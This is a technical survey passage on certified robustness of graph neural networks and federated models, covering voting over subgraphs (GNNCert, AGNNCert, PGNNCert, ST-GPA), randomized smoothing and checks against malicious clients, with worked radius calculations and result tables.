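*GNNCert* (Xia, Yang et al., 2024) applies this kind of division to graph classification, where an attacker might, for example, edit the graph of a malicious program to evade a detector. By default, GNNCert splits the edges of the test graph into 30 groups and makes a subgraph from each group, keeping all the nodes and their features. A single trained classifier labels every subgraph, and the majority label is the output. Each vote requires one pass through the network, whereas in the federated ensembles it requires a whole training run. Xia and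 colleagues also train the classifier on subgraphs of the training graphs, which makes it better at classifying subgraphs and increases certified accuracy.

GNNCert defends against changes to node features by dividing the features among the subgraphs instead. Each subgraph keeps all the edges and the features of only one group of nodes, and GNNCert sets the other feature vectors to zero. An attacker who rewrites one node's features can therefore corrupt only one vote.

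Covering both edge and feature changes requires a subgraph for every combination of an edge group and a feature group. With 30 groups of each, there are 900 subgraphs. Each edge appears in 30 of them, so $d_h=30$. Even a unanimous vote, which withstands 450 corrupted subgraphs, therefore certifies only 15 changes. Dividing only the edges into 30 groups also certifies 15 edge changes when the vote is unanimous, and each subgraph retains much more of the graph.

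On MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules, GNNCert reached a certified accuracy of 92% against one added or deleted edge. In a variant where the number of subgraphs depended on the size of the molecule, certified accuracy was 90% for one edge and 54% for five. The test set contained only 63 molecules, so each one accounts for 1.6 percentage points. Dividing the graphs into subgraphs lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 3% on six of the eight datasets and by up to 15% on the other two.

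Xia and colleagues compared GNNCert with three methods based on randomized smoothing, each of which classified 1,000 noisy copies of every test graph. GNNCert had higher certified accuracy in most cases and was much faster. On NCI1, another set of molecules, it processed the test set in 22 seconds, while the smoothing methods took between 525 and 4,488 seconds. When those methods were also limited to 30 copies, their certified accuracy dropped quickly. This is partly because they estimate vote shares from a sample. At an error rate of 0.001, even 30 unanimous sampled votes only show that the true share is at least 0.79, whereas GNNCert counts all its votes and doesn't need to estimate the share.

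### Injecting a node with many edges

Dividing a graph by its edges gives weak protection against new nodes. If an attacker creates a fake account on a social network and links it to 50 others, the 50 new edges can fall into 50 different parts and corrupt 50 votes. A prediction that withstands at most 25 corrupted votes has no guarantee against even one such account.

*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) solves this by dividing the graph by its nodes. Two obvious ways of doing so fail. If each part contains only its own nodes, every node appears in a single part, so a node classifier gets only one vote per node. If each part instead contains all the nodes and every edge that touches a node in its group, the fake account's edges also appear in the parts its 50 neighbours are assigned to. Messages travel along those edges in both directions, so the account can still influence predictions in all those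 parts.

Li and Wang solve this by replacing every edge with two arrows, one in each direction, and assigning each arrow to a part by the ID of the node it starts from. Suppose the fake account belongs to part 7. All its outgoing arrows are in part 7, where it can send messages to its 50 neighbours. In every other part it can only receive messages, which change its own representation but no other node's. For any other node, the attack can therefore change only the vote from part 7, however many links the account has. A prediction that withstands 25 corrupted votes is now safe against 25 fake accounts with unlimited links.

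The argument works only if a message's weight does not depend on how many outgoing arrows its sender has. Otherwise, adding an arrow from an account to the fake account would also change the messages that the first account sends to everyone else. Li and Wang's version of the GCN meets this condition because it averages the incoming messages.

A new edge between two existing nodes $u$ and $v$ still changes at most one vote per node. The arrow from $u$ to $v$ lies in the part of $u$, and the arrow from $v$ to $u$ lies in the part of $v$. If these parts differ, the arrow to $v$ can change only the prediction for $v$, and the arrow to $u$ can change only the prediction for $u$.

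In graph classification, the pooling step would still pass on the features of nodes that send no messages. Li and Wang therefore remove all nodes from other groups from each part. An edge survives only if both its ends are in the same group, which is true of about one edge in 30 when there are 30 parts. To make up for the lost connections, they add a node with zero features to each part, with a directed edge to it from every remaining node.

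| One change by the attacker | Votes lost when dividing by edges | Votes lost when dividing by nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or deleting an edge | 1 | 1 |
| Injecting or deleting a node with 50 edges | Up to 50 | 1 |
| Changing the features of another node with 50 edges | Up to 50 | 1 |
| Changing the features of the node to be classified | All | All |

The last row shows a serious gap in the guarantee for node classification. The proof shows that a node without outgoing arrows cannot influence *other* nodes, but the node being classified keeps its own features in every part. Li and Wang give the example of fake users who edit their profiles to escape detection. When a user edits the profile being classified, all the votes may change, and the certificate does not apply.

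Li and Wang report a certified accuracy of about 70% against 200 changes in node classification and about 60% against 10 changes in graph classification. They also compared AGNNCert with a smoothing method designed for injected nodes, allowing each new node five edges. Division by nodes had much higher certified accuracy than smoothing. On PubMed, a citation network with 19,717 papers, testing took 43 seconds with division by nodes and almost 17 hours with smoothing. On a graph of more than two million Amazon products, dividing into 80 parts lowered ordinary accuracy from 72% to 68% and raised the test time from about one second to 107 seconds.

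### Dividing the graph before training

GNNCert and AGNNCert assume that the model is clean. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) extends both kinds of division to poisoned training data. Its method, PGNNCert, divides every training graph into parts and trains a separate model for each part number, so model 7 trains on part 7 of every training graph. At prediction time, PGNNCert divides the test graph with the same hash, and model 7 classifies part 7 of that graph.

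In node classification, a poisoned edge is usually still in the graph at prediction time. The hash assigns it to the same part during training and prediction, so the edge can corrupt both the training and the input of one model, but it can change only that model's vote.

Dividing by nodes is less favourable here than at prediction time. A new edge between $u$ and $v$ adds an arrow to two parts, which can change how both models train. Either model may then label any node differently, not just $u$ or $v$. In node classification, an edge change can therefore change two votes, or $d_h=2$ in the terms of Gosch and colleagues, while an injected node can still change only one. In graph classification, an edge change can also change only one vote, because the edge disappears unless both its ends belong to the same part.

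Li and colleagues tested PGNNCert on four datasets for node classification (the citation networks Cora-ML, CiteSeer and PubMed, and a graph of Amazon products) and four sets of molecules and proteins for graph classification. They used 50 parts for node classification and 60 for graph classification, and report that the method tolerates up to 25 and 30 changes respectively, the largest radii that 50 and 60 votes allow. On Cora-ML, with the graph divided by nodes into 60 parts, certified accuracy was 58.8% at a budget of 25, which covers 25 injected nodes but only 12 changed edges. A known poisoning attack with 40 changes, more than any certificate from 60 votes can cover, lowered accuracy only from 67.5% to 66.1%.

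For graph classification, Li and colleagues compared PGNNCert with bagging, which trains many models on random samples of the training graphs. PROTEINS and DD are datasets of proteins, each with one of two labels. The table gives certified accuracy in percent against changes to edges anywhere in the training set.

| Dataset | Method | No change | 5 edges | 10 edges | 15 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
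| PROTEINS | Bagging | 75.6 | 20.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PROTEINS | PGNNCert, by edges | 74.4 | 51.8 | 26.0 | 0.0 |
| PROTEINS | PGNNCert, by nodes | 77.8 | 47.4 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| DD | Bagging | 78.5 | 31.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DD | PGNNCert, by edges | 79.2 | 57.8 | 33.0 | 6.3 |
| DD | PGNNCert, by nodes | 77.1 | 34.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

PGNNCert clearly improves on bagging, but the guarantees are still weak. At 10 edges, all the figures in the table are well below 50%. With two labels, always predicting the more common one would be correct at least half the time, and no attack on the input could change that prediction.

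### Comparison with a classifier that ignores edges

In node classification, the relevant baseline is a graph-free model, which classifies each node by its own features. Edge changes can't affect its predictions, so its 74.0% accuracy on Cora-ML is also its certified accuracy against them at every radius. If a graph model's certified accuracy is lower at some radius, a defender concerned with attacks of that size gets a better guarantee from the baseline and avoids the extra computation of an ensemble. The graph model could still be worth using if it is more accurate when there is no attack.

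Gosch and colleagues ran PGNNCert's published code on its own data splits, with graphs divided by node into 60 parts. Its certified accuracy against edge changes was below the baseline on every dataset they tested, so they call its edge certificates vacuous. They also object that its feature certificate applies only to graph classification, because in node classification every part contains all the nodes and their features.

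In node classification, PGNNCert's protection against injected nodes gives it no advantage over a baseline that ignores edges and trains only on labelled nodes. PGNNCert assumes that injected nodes are not among the labelled training nodes, so the baseline never uses them. In graph classification, injected nodes can change the output of a classifier that ignores edges, because it still depends on which nodes the graph contains and on their features.

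AGNNCert has a similar weakness. To withstand 200 changes, it needs at least 400 parts. A paper with six citation links has a neighbour in at most six of them. In the other 394 or more it has no neighbours, and because AGNNCert uses the same trained model for every part, these parts all return the same label. The vote is at least 394 to 6, so the radius is at least 194. But the winning label is the one the model assigns from the paper's own features alone. Deleting all the edges and running the model once would give the same label, with an unlimited radius against every change that AGNNCert covers.

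This is true of any node with fewer links than half the number of parts. On Cora-ML, where Li and Wang give an average of 5.6 links per paper, this includes most nodes whenever there are enough parts for a large radius. Edges can matter more in denser graphs, but even a product with 50 links would have none of them in about 43 of 80 parts on average.

A trivial baseline also helps in judging graph classification results. Li and Wang tested AGNNCert on Big-Vul, a set of graphs built from program functions, and report that it can withstand up to 24 changed edges. About 60% of these functions are vulnerable, so always answering "vulnerable" would be about 60% accurate. AGNNCert's accuracy without any attack was 69%, so its certified accuracy can exceed this baseline by at most about nine percentage points.

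### Too few labels and edges to divide

Plain partitioning works much better on images than on graphs because image datasets are larger. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so splitting them into 1,000 parts still leaves 50 in each. According to Gosch and colleagues, this is enough for a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 flipped labels. The version of Cora-ML they use has only 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges.

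If 40% of the nodes have labels and the defender divides these labels into 281 parts, each part receives four labels on average. There are seven classes, so a model trained on four labels has no examples of at least three of them. The largest possible radius is 140 flipped labels, but the models are too inaccurate for this to be useful. Without any attack, the ensemble's accuracy is roughly 40% with 80 parts and just over 20% with 100, compared with 78.77% for a GCN trained on the undivided data.

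Dividing the edges gives every model all the training labels but few edges. At 50 parts, each part has about 160 edges, which can touch at most 320 of the 2,810 nodes. Gosch and colleagues found almost no connectivity beyond this point. A GCN without edges is equivalent to the graph-free baseline, so the ensemble loses the benefit of using a graph model. In their experiments, the ensemble fell below the baseline at about 30 parts, where the largest possible radius is 15.

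### Adding labels and edges to each part

The remedy of Gosch and colleagues is Self-Training Graph Partition Aggregation, or ST-GPA, in which each part generates additional training data for itself. Against flipped labels, the defender first hashes the known labels into parts. Each part keeps the whole graph and all the features, since the attacker cannot change them in this setting. Label propagation then spreads the few known labels along the edges. If $Y$ is a matrix with a 1 for each known label and 0 elsewhere, the method starts from $S^{(0)}=Y$ and repeats

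$$S^{(i+1)}=\alpha D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}S^{(i)}+(1-\alpha)Y,$$

where $A$ is the adjacency matrix, $D$ contains the node degrees and $\alpha$ is 0.9. The first term passes scores between neighbours, and the second keeps pulling them back towards the known labels. When the scores settle, or after 100 rounds, the 50 nodes with the highest scores in each class receive that class as a pseudo-label.

A GNN then trains on the known labels and the pseudo-labels, and its most confident predictions become further pseudo-labels. The final model for the part trains on all of these labels, and the models from all the parts vote. Propagation works best as the first step because it needs no training, and when the smaller datasets are split into 80 parts, each part has only about ten real labels, too few for a GNN to learn from.

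To defend against changes to edges, the method gives each part all the training labels and features but only a share of the edges. A first GNN trains on this sparse graph and estimates how likely each node is to belong to each class. The method then adds pseudo-edges between nodes that probably share a class, starting with the pairs in which the model is most confident, and a second GNN trains on the enlarged graph. There can be up to 20 times as many pseudo-edges as edges in the original graph. Checking every pair of nodes would be slow, so Gosch and colleagues sort the nodes by confidence and examine only pairs that could come next in the ranking.

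The certificate remains valid because each part generates its pseudo-labels and pseudo-edges only from its own items and from data the attacker cannot change. A poisoned label may produce dozens of wrong pseudo-labels, but they all stay in the same part and affect only one vote.

### The certified results of ST-GPA

ST-GPA typically brought the ensembles' accuracy without attacks back to between 70% and 80%, and certified accuracy fell much more slowly as the number of changes grew. It worked with three kinds of GNN and with a graph transformer. On a two-class version of Cora-ML, its certified accuracy was 66.5% with 5% of the labels flipped and 36.2% with 10% flipped. An exact certificate for infinitely wide networks, which works only with small numbers of labels, reached 68.7% and 32.6%. The 66.5% result had a standard deviation of 17.8 points between runs, so the comparison at 5% does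 not show which method is better.

Against edge changes, Gosch and colleagues could use 800 parts, which allows a radius of up to 400, or about 5% of the edges in Cora-ML. Certified accuracy stayed above the graph-free baseline for part of that range. The potential gain depends on the dataset. On PubMed, an undefended GCN has 83.7% accuracy and the baseline has 73.1%, a much larger gap than on Cora-ML. On CiteSeer, the GCN does no better than the baseline.

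With 800 parts, however, each part of Cora-ML contains only about ten real edges, and the rest are pseudo-edges that the first GNN inferred mainly from features and labels. The real citation links can therefore contribute very little. A fairer baseline would follow the same procedure without real edges, and would also be immune to edge changes. Gosch and colleagues instead compare ST-GPA with a plain feature classifier, so their results do not separate the benefit of the graph from that of self-training. If the version without real edges were just as accurate, there would be no reason to divide the edges and vote.

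Certifying against poisoned labels and poisoned edges at once is harder because each part has only a share of each. PubMed is large enough to split into 250 parts, but the smaller datasets typically allow only about ten, and hardly any of their predictions are certified against even one poisoned label or edge.

ST-GPA also relies on homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a label. In a heterophilic graph, where most edges join nodes with different labels, propagation gives many nodes the wrong pseudo-label, and pseudo-edges between nodes of the same class misrepresent the graph. In Gosch and colleagues' tests on synthetic graphs, the method began to help when at least 60% of the edges joined nodes with the same label, and it worked well when the share exceeded 70%. In Cora the share is 81%. They suggest that heterophilic graphs will need other ways of generating labels and edges,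 although the vote would still be valid.

On large graphs, the label certificate is practical but the edge certificate is not. Gosch and colleagues certified predictions against flipped labels on ogbn-arxiv, a network of 169,343 papers, and training took about 41 seconds per part. With as many pseudo-edges as real ones, each part took 68 seconds on the same network, or about 15 hours for 800 parts on one graphics card. The method usually needs several times as many pseudo-edges, which takes more time and memory. Parts can train in parallel, but each still requires memory for a graph denser than the original.

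## Adding noise to inputs of a federated model

Voting over groups of clients or parts of a graph works when the attacker's changes can be counted. But an attacker may alter every pixel of an image slightly, so Cohen and colleagues limit the Euclidean length of the change instead. A single model labels noisy copies of one input, and these labels are the votes. Their proof doesn't depend on how the model was trained, so it applies unchanged to a federated model.

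### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Let $f$ be the base model. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel of the input $x$ and outputs the label that $f$ returns most often:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\mathbb P\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

Suppose $f$ returns the winning label $A$ with probability at least $p_A$, and every other label with probability at most $p_B$. Then no change shorter than

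$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the prediction. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. In practice one usually assumes that all the remaining votes go to a single rival, so that $p_B=1-p_A$ and the radius becomes $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

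For two labels, the proof starts from a fixed change $\delta$ and the only known fact about $f$, which is that it returns $A$ on at least a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies of $x$. The worst case is the model that meets this condition and returns $A$ least often on noisy copies of $x+\delta$. If even that model returns $A$ more than half the time, so does every model that meets the condition, including $f$.

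The worst model spends its votes for $A$ on points that are common among the noisy copies of $x$ and rare among those of $x+\delta$. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about statistical tests, makes this exact. The worst model ranks all points by the ratio of the two probability densities, then returns $A$ from the top of the ranking downwards until it has used up the share $p_A$. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, this ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of $\delta$. The worst model therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, at a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$. On noisy copies of $x+\delta$ it returns $A$ with probability

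$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which is above one half exactly when $\delta$ is shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. In the example, a change of length 0.5 lowers the share of $A$ from 99% to 91% at worst, and it takes a length of 1.16 to bring it down to 50%.

To estimate $p_A$, Cohen and colleagues first classify 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning label. They then classify 100,000 fresh copies and compute a Clopper–Pearson bound on the share that receive that label. They use separate samples because picking the label and measuring its share on the same sample would bias the result. The procedure took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics card.

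More noise gives a larger radius only if the model can still recognise the images. At $\sigma=1$, a share of 0.99 would certify a radius of 2.33, but if the extra noise cuts the share to 0.85, the radius is 1.04, smaller than before. The base model also has to train on noisy images, because an ordinary training set contains nothing like them. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) report an average certified radius close to zero on CIFAR-10's ship images for a network trained without noise. Training the same network with noise at $\sigma=0.25$ raised it to about 0.5.

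### Training on noise at the clients

In federated learning the clients have to add this noise themselves, because the server never sees their images. *Certifiably-Robust Federated Adversarial Learning via Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Goldhahn and colleagues, 2021) combines the noise with adversarial training. Each client looks for the small change to a training image that most damages the smoothed prediction, then trains on noisy copies of the changed image. The server averages the resulting models as usual.

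Chen and colleagues simulated 1,000 devices, each with 500 CIFAR-10 images, and 100 devices took part in each round. Certified accuracy was slightly lower than with the same method on pooled data. It was almost the same whether half of each device's images came from one class or the classes were evenly mixed. Adversarial training without noise gave poor certified accuracy.

The clients' data differed only mildly in this test. Each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images must have been on about ten devices, and even the less balanced devices held around 28 images of each of the other classes. Federated training can reduce accuracy more on harder data, judging by adversarial training without certificates. *FAT* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) used handwritten characters from 3,500 users and found that training did not converge until the clients started with only 10% adversarial examples. The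 final model's accuracy was 34% under a standard attack and 72% without one, compared with 37% and 82% for a centrally trained model.

Adversarial training also takes more computing power than many clients have. *SAFE* (2026), a system for brain–computer interfaces, therefore generates its adversarial examples with a one-step attack, which reduces the computation needed for training but provides no robustness certificate.

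### Local, federated and personalised models

A client could also train a robust model alone, using only its own data. In *Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) tested when this is good enough. They divided CIFAR-10 at random among 4, 10 or 20 clients and trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, for 90 passes over the data, averaging the clients' models after every second pass. For comparison, they also trained a separate model on each client's data. They certified 500 test images per client, using 100,000 noisy copies of each image.

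Their certificates cover rotations and shifts of the image as well as changes to pixel values. For rotations, the noise is added to the angle, and the radius is also an angle. For example, if the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 10 degrees and the share is 0.99, the prediction is certified against any rotation of less than 23 degrees.

With four clients, each had 12,500 training images, and local training could produce an accurate and robust model. With 10 or 20 clients, federated training improved certified robustness to rotations by more than 20%. Local training also left a much wider gap between the best and the worst client.

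Personalisation means that each client trains the finished global model a little further on its own data. Personalisation made little difference to certified accuracy when the clients had already trained the global model with the right noise. It helped a great deal when ten clients had trained the global model without noise and each then added noise only while personalising. At low noise levels, these personalised models clearly beat models that clients had trained alone with noise from the start, despite far less training on noisy images. At higher noise levels the two were about equal, but with 100 clients, and so only 500 images each, the personalised models were ahead again. A client can therefore get a useful certificate even if the other clients don't train for robustness.

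Alfarra and colleagues also tried a mixture of global and local models, in which the clients minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\lambda\,\mathcal L_i(\theta_i)+(1-\lambda)\,\lVert\theta_i-\bar\theta\rVert_2^2\Big).$$

Client $i$ has its own parameters $\theta_i$ and training error $\mathcal L_i$, and $\bar\theta$ is the average of all clients' parameters. At $\lambda=1$ every client trains alone, and smaller values pull the models towards the average. Against rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10, almost any mixture of local and global training had a larger average certified radius than plain federated averaging. The best value was $\lambda=0.1$, the least personalised setting tested, and robustness fell as the local models moved away from the global one. The best value varied for other datasets and perturbations.

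All of these clients held the same mix of classes, so a model had little to adapt to locally, and the benefit of the mixture probably has another cause. Alfarra and colleagues regard the even split as the best case for local training, because each client's data then represent the whole. That is less obvious if a client's test images are as skewed toward a few classes as its training images. A client that sees only two classes has an easier task than one that must distinguish ten, and it might do well training only on its own data.

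Personalisation can also help defend against attacks from inside the federation. Every client receives the global model and can use it to build adversarial examples against the others, but it does not know their personalised models. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, cites tests in which personalised adversarial training raised robustness to such attacks by 60% over standard approaches. A smoothing certificate does not depend on this secrecy, since it holds even when the attacker knows the model completely.

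### Certifying without a central test set

The server usually has no test images, so the clients have to measure certified accuracy themselves. Weighting their results by data size can give a misleading average. For example, if one client has a certified accuracy of 80% on 900 pictures of cats and another has 40% on 100 pictures of dogs, the weighted average is 76%. But if the model will see cats and dogs equally often, the right figure is 60%.

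*FedCert* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) sets the weights so that the combined mix of classes is as close as possible to the mix expected in use. It first merges clients with little data into larger virtual clients, whose figures are more reliable. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, its estimates were consistently closer to the true certified accuracy than those of the baselines. The server must know the future mix of classes, and the method assumes that a given class looks the same on every client. It also relies on figures reported by the clients, which a malicious client can falsify.

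*Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (Najafi, Mahdizadeh Sani and Farnia, 2025) gives a related guarantee about how well a model will perform overall on a different network of clients, whose data follow other distributions. It does not guarantee that an individual prediction will withstand an attack.

Certifying predictions on the clients is slow because a phone would have to run its model tens of thousands of times per image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of this sampling with calculations on the model's output probabilities, which have far fewer dimensions than an image. The method needs no training on noise, and it ran up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing on two small devices, a Jetson Orin Nano and a Raspberry Pi 4. If it works as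 well on federated models, clients could certify their own predictions without training on noise.

### What a malicious client can do to the radius

The smoothing certificate covers changes to test inputs and assumes honest training. The radius formula still holds for a poisoned model, but the certified label and radius are then the poisoned model's. An example is the backdoor that makes a model label striped cars as birds. If the model returns "bird" for 99% of the noisy copies of such a car, the certificate guarantees "bird" within a radius of 1.16.

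The certificate still gives some protection against a backdoor. If the poisoned model classifies a clean image correctly with a certified radius of 1.16, no trigger with a norm below 1.16 can change that prediction. The attacker must use a larger trigger or poison the model so that the radius around clean images shrinks.

Mehra and colleagues measured how much poisoning can shrink the certified radius in centralised training. Their attacker makes imperceptible changes to training images of one class, keeps the labels correct, and optimises the changes to reduce that class's average certified radius. With noise at $\sigma=0.25$, the average radius for ships in CIFAR-10 fell from 0.52 to 0.06, and the share of ships with any certified radius fell from 86% to 27%. For the digit 8 in MNIST, the average radius fell from 0.90 to 0.33. Combining noise with adversarial training, as Chen and colleagues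 do, reduced the damage, but the average radius for ships still fell from 0.50 to 0.27.

Chen and colleagues and Alfarra and colleagues trained with honest clients only, so their experiments do not show how malicious clients would affect the radius of a federated model. Under plain averaging, a malicious client is more powerful than Mehra and colleagues' attacker because it can send any parameters. The closest federated measurements are of accuracy under a standard attack. In 2020 experiments by Zizzo and colleagues, 24 malicious clients out of 51 cut this accuracy on MNIST from 93% to 46%, even though the server averaged only the values nearest the median of each parameter. Ordinary accuracy fell only from 99% to 94%, so a server that monitored only ordinary accuracy could easily have missed the loss of robustness.

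A malicious client can also make a model look more robust than it is. Standard attacks use the model's gradient, which shows how the output responds to each pixel, and defensive distillation makes that gradient vanish. When the server used Krum, a rule that adopts the single update most similar to its neighbours, malicious clients got it to accept a distilled model. That model classified 82% of images correctly under the standard attack but only 0.3% under an attack that restored the gradient.

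### Certification as a check on the clients

Vanishing gradients can make an attack on a model fail, but they cannot make a certificate overstate the model's robustness. *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) uses this to detect tampering. After each round, the server certifies the new model on its own clean images and discards the round if the results have become much worse. To compute a certificate, it encloses all permitted versions of an image in one geometric shape and tracks that shape through the network layer by layer, without adding noise.

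In the experiments, 175 of the 500 clients were malicious, and each round used five clients. At that rate, malicious clients are the majority in about 23% of rounds, which is enough to defeat the median. The table shows three MNIST models, two of which the attackers tampered with. The budget is the largest change to any one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under a standard attack, budget 0.25 | Certified accuracy, budget 0.1 |
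|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 98.8% | 92.0% | 91.4% |
| Distilled | 97.2% | 95.2% | 0% |
| Backdoored | 98.8% | 94.1% | 0% |

The two compromised models look at least as robust as the honest one on the usual tests. At a budget of 0.25, even the honest model has no certified predictions, so the server has to use a finer measure and compare how far each image is from being certified.

Zizzo and colleagues then gave the attackers the server's exact test images and let them try to train a model that would pass the check on those images but remain weak on others. With 500 images, the attackers had not found such a model after 72 hours, and the server in the experiment used 1,000. Requiring the model to pass on more images also made it more robust on the others. These results are good evidence that the check works, but they don't prove it, because the certificates don't cover images outside the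 server's set. The same check would be slow with randomized smoothing, taking more than four hours per round for 1,000 images at 15 seconds each.

To certify a model against both poisoned training and changed inputs, a method has to randomise both. Rose and Oprea do this for centralised training by adding noise to a random subset of the training set and to the test input. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) also treats training and prediction as one random procedure, with guarantees for either stage alone as special cases. Zizzo and colleagues point out that malicious clients in federated learning may not add the noise. The server therefore has to add it to something it controls, such as the global model's parameters.

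## Adding noise to graphs

Randomized smoothing also works on graphs, but the noise has to suit edges and binary features, so it adds and deletes edges at random instead of shifting pixel values. The radius is then measured in changed edges or feature entries, as it is for the voting methods.

### Why Gaussian noise does not suit edges

Gaussian noise would turn the zeros and ones of an adjacency matrix into fractions, some of them negative. Cora-ML has 7,981 edges among almost four million pairs of nodes, but each noisy copy would have a weighted edge between every pair. A GCN also divides by the square roots of the node degrees, and a degree has no real square root if negative weights push it below zero. Binary features, which record whether a word occurs in a paper, would also lose their meaning if noise turned them into fractions.

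The Gaussian certificate would still be valid, but its radius would be small. Flipping $r$ entries between 0 and 1 is a change of Euclidean length $\sqrt r$. At $\sigma=0.5$ and a winning share of 99%, the radius is 1.16, which covers a change to only one edge. Doubling $\sigma$ would cover changes to five edges if the share stayed at 99%, but the noise would then be as large as the difference between an edge and no edge.

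### Flipping every entry with the same probability

*Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) uses noise that keeps the graph binary by leaving each entry unchanged with probability $\beta$ and flipping it with probability $1-\beta$. It proves a tight certified radius that holds for any graph model.

With the default $\beta=0.7$ and 50,000 noisy copies, a smoothed GCN on Cora reached a certified accuracy of 55% against five added or deleted edges, 50% against 10 and 49% against 15. On MUTAG, a different graph network reached 45%, 45% and 40% against the same numbers of edge changes, which is worse than always predicting the more common of the two labels.

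The Cora result assumes that the attacker can change only the links of the node being classified, and the noise is limited to those links too. A paper in Cora has about four links and 2,700 other papers it could be linked to, so flipping 30% of the entries deletes about one real link and adds about 810 random ones. The few real links that remain give the model very little information. At $\beta=0.5$ they give it none, because every pattern of links is equally likely whatever the true graph. Wang and colleagues found that certified accuracy then stays the same for any number of changed edges, since the model can use only the node features, as the graph-free baseline does.

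Adding noise to the whole graph causes the same problem at much lower noise levels. Flipping 1% of the entries in Cora-ML deletes about 80 edges and adds about 39,000. As Bojchevski and colleagues point out, this gives each node around 28 random links, compared with about six real ones.

### Separate probabilities for adding and deleting

Bojchevski and colleagues therefore use two probabilities. The noise deletes each existing edge with probability $p_-$ and adds each missing one with probability $p_+$, which can be far smaller. In one experiment on Cora-ML they set $p_-=0.4$ and $p_+=0.00002$, which deletes about 3,200 edges and adds about 80. They call this sparsity-aware smoothing. It also works for binary features, where deleting an entry removes a word from a paper's description.

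To compute a certificate, fix the number of additions $r_a$ and deletions $r_d$. The clean and the attacked graph differ in exactly $r_a+r_d$ entries, and the noise treats all other entries the same way in both, so only these entries matter. Sort the possible noisy graphs into regions by the number $q$ of these entries that differ from the clean graph. Within each region, the probability of drawing a given noisy graph from the clean graph, divided by the probability of drawing it from the attacked graph, is always

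$$\eta_q=\left(\frac{1-p_+}{p_-}\right)^{r_a}\left(\frac{1-p_-}{p_+}\right)^{r_d}\left(\frac{p_-}{1-p_-}\cdot\frac{p_+}{1-p_+}\right)^{q}.$$

There are only $r_a+r_d+1$ regions, however large the graph is. The probability of reaching a region from the clean graph is the probability of exactly $q$ flips when $r_a$ entries flip with probability $p_+$ and $r_d$ entries flip with probability $p_-$.

As with Gaussian noise, the proof assumes the worst base model with the observed vote share. This model returns the winning label in regions taken in decreasing order of $\eta_q$, until it reaches that vote share.

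Take $p_-=0.6$, $p_+=0.01$, a winning share of at least 99% and an attacker who adds two edges:

| Added edges present in the noisy copy | Probability from the clean graph | Probability from the attacked graph | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.01% | 36% | 2.72 |
| 1 | 1.98% | 48% | 0.041 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 16% | 0.0006 |

The worst model returns the winning label on everything in the top row, which accounts for 98.01 of that label's 99 percentage points. The remaining 0.99 points cover half of the middle row. On the attacked graph, the winning label gets at least 36% plus half of 48%, or 60%, which is more than half, so the certificate holds. With three added edges, the label's share is at least 50.5%, but with four it can fall to 39%, so the certified radius is three additions. The same calculation gives a radius of seven deletions.

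The answer does not depend on which edges the attacker changes, so one calculation covers every attack with the same numbers of additions and deletions. It also covers all nodes with the same vote shares. Earlier methods used many more regions. For ImageNet photographs with 256 possible values per entry, Bojchevski and colleagues cut the calculation time from four days to 2.5 milliseconds without weakening the certificate.

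They also measured how much the separate probabilities help against changes to node features. The table shows the largest certified radius for a GCN, averaged over all nodes.

| Noise | Average radius, deleted entries | Average radius, added entries |
|---|---|---|
| $p_-=p_+=0.1$ | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| $p_-=0.6$, $p_+=0.01$ | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| $p_-=0.8$, $p_+=0.01$ | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| $p_-=0.8$, $p_+=0$ | 18.66 | 2.14 |

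When the probabilities were equal, 0.1 was the highest value that still gave reasonable accuracy. When they were set separately, feature noise changed clean accuracy by at most 2% at the levels tested. Edge noise reduced it more, and certificates against added edges were the hardest to obtain. Bojchevski and colleagues conclude that none of the three graph models they tested is really robust, especially to changes in structure.

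### When the noise only deletes edges

The last row of the table describes noise that only deletes, for which the worst case can be calculated in one line. For example, suppose the noise deletes each edge with probability 0.9 and the winning label gets at least 99% of the votes.

An attacker adds $r$ edges. No noisy copy of the clean graph contains any of them. The noise removes all of them from the attacked graph with probability $0.9^r$, and in those copies the model sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. The proof assumes that it answers wrongly in all the others, so the certificate requires

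$$0.99\times0.9^{r}>\tfrac12 .$$

At six edges the left side is 0.526 and at seven it is 0.474, so the radius is six.

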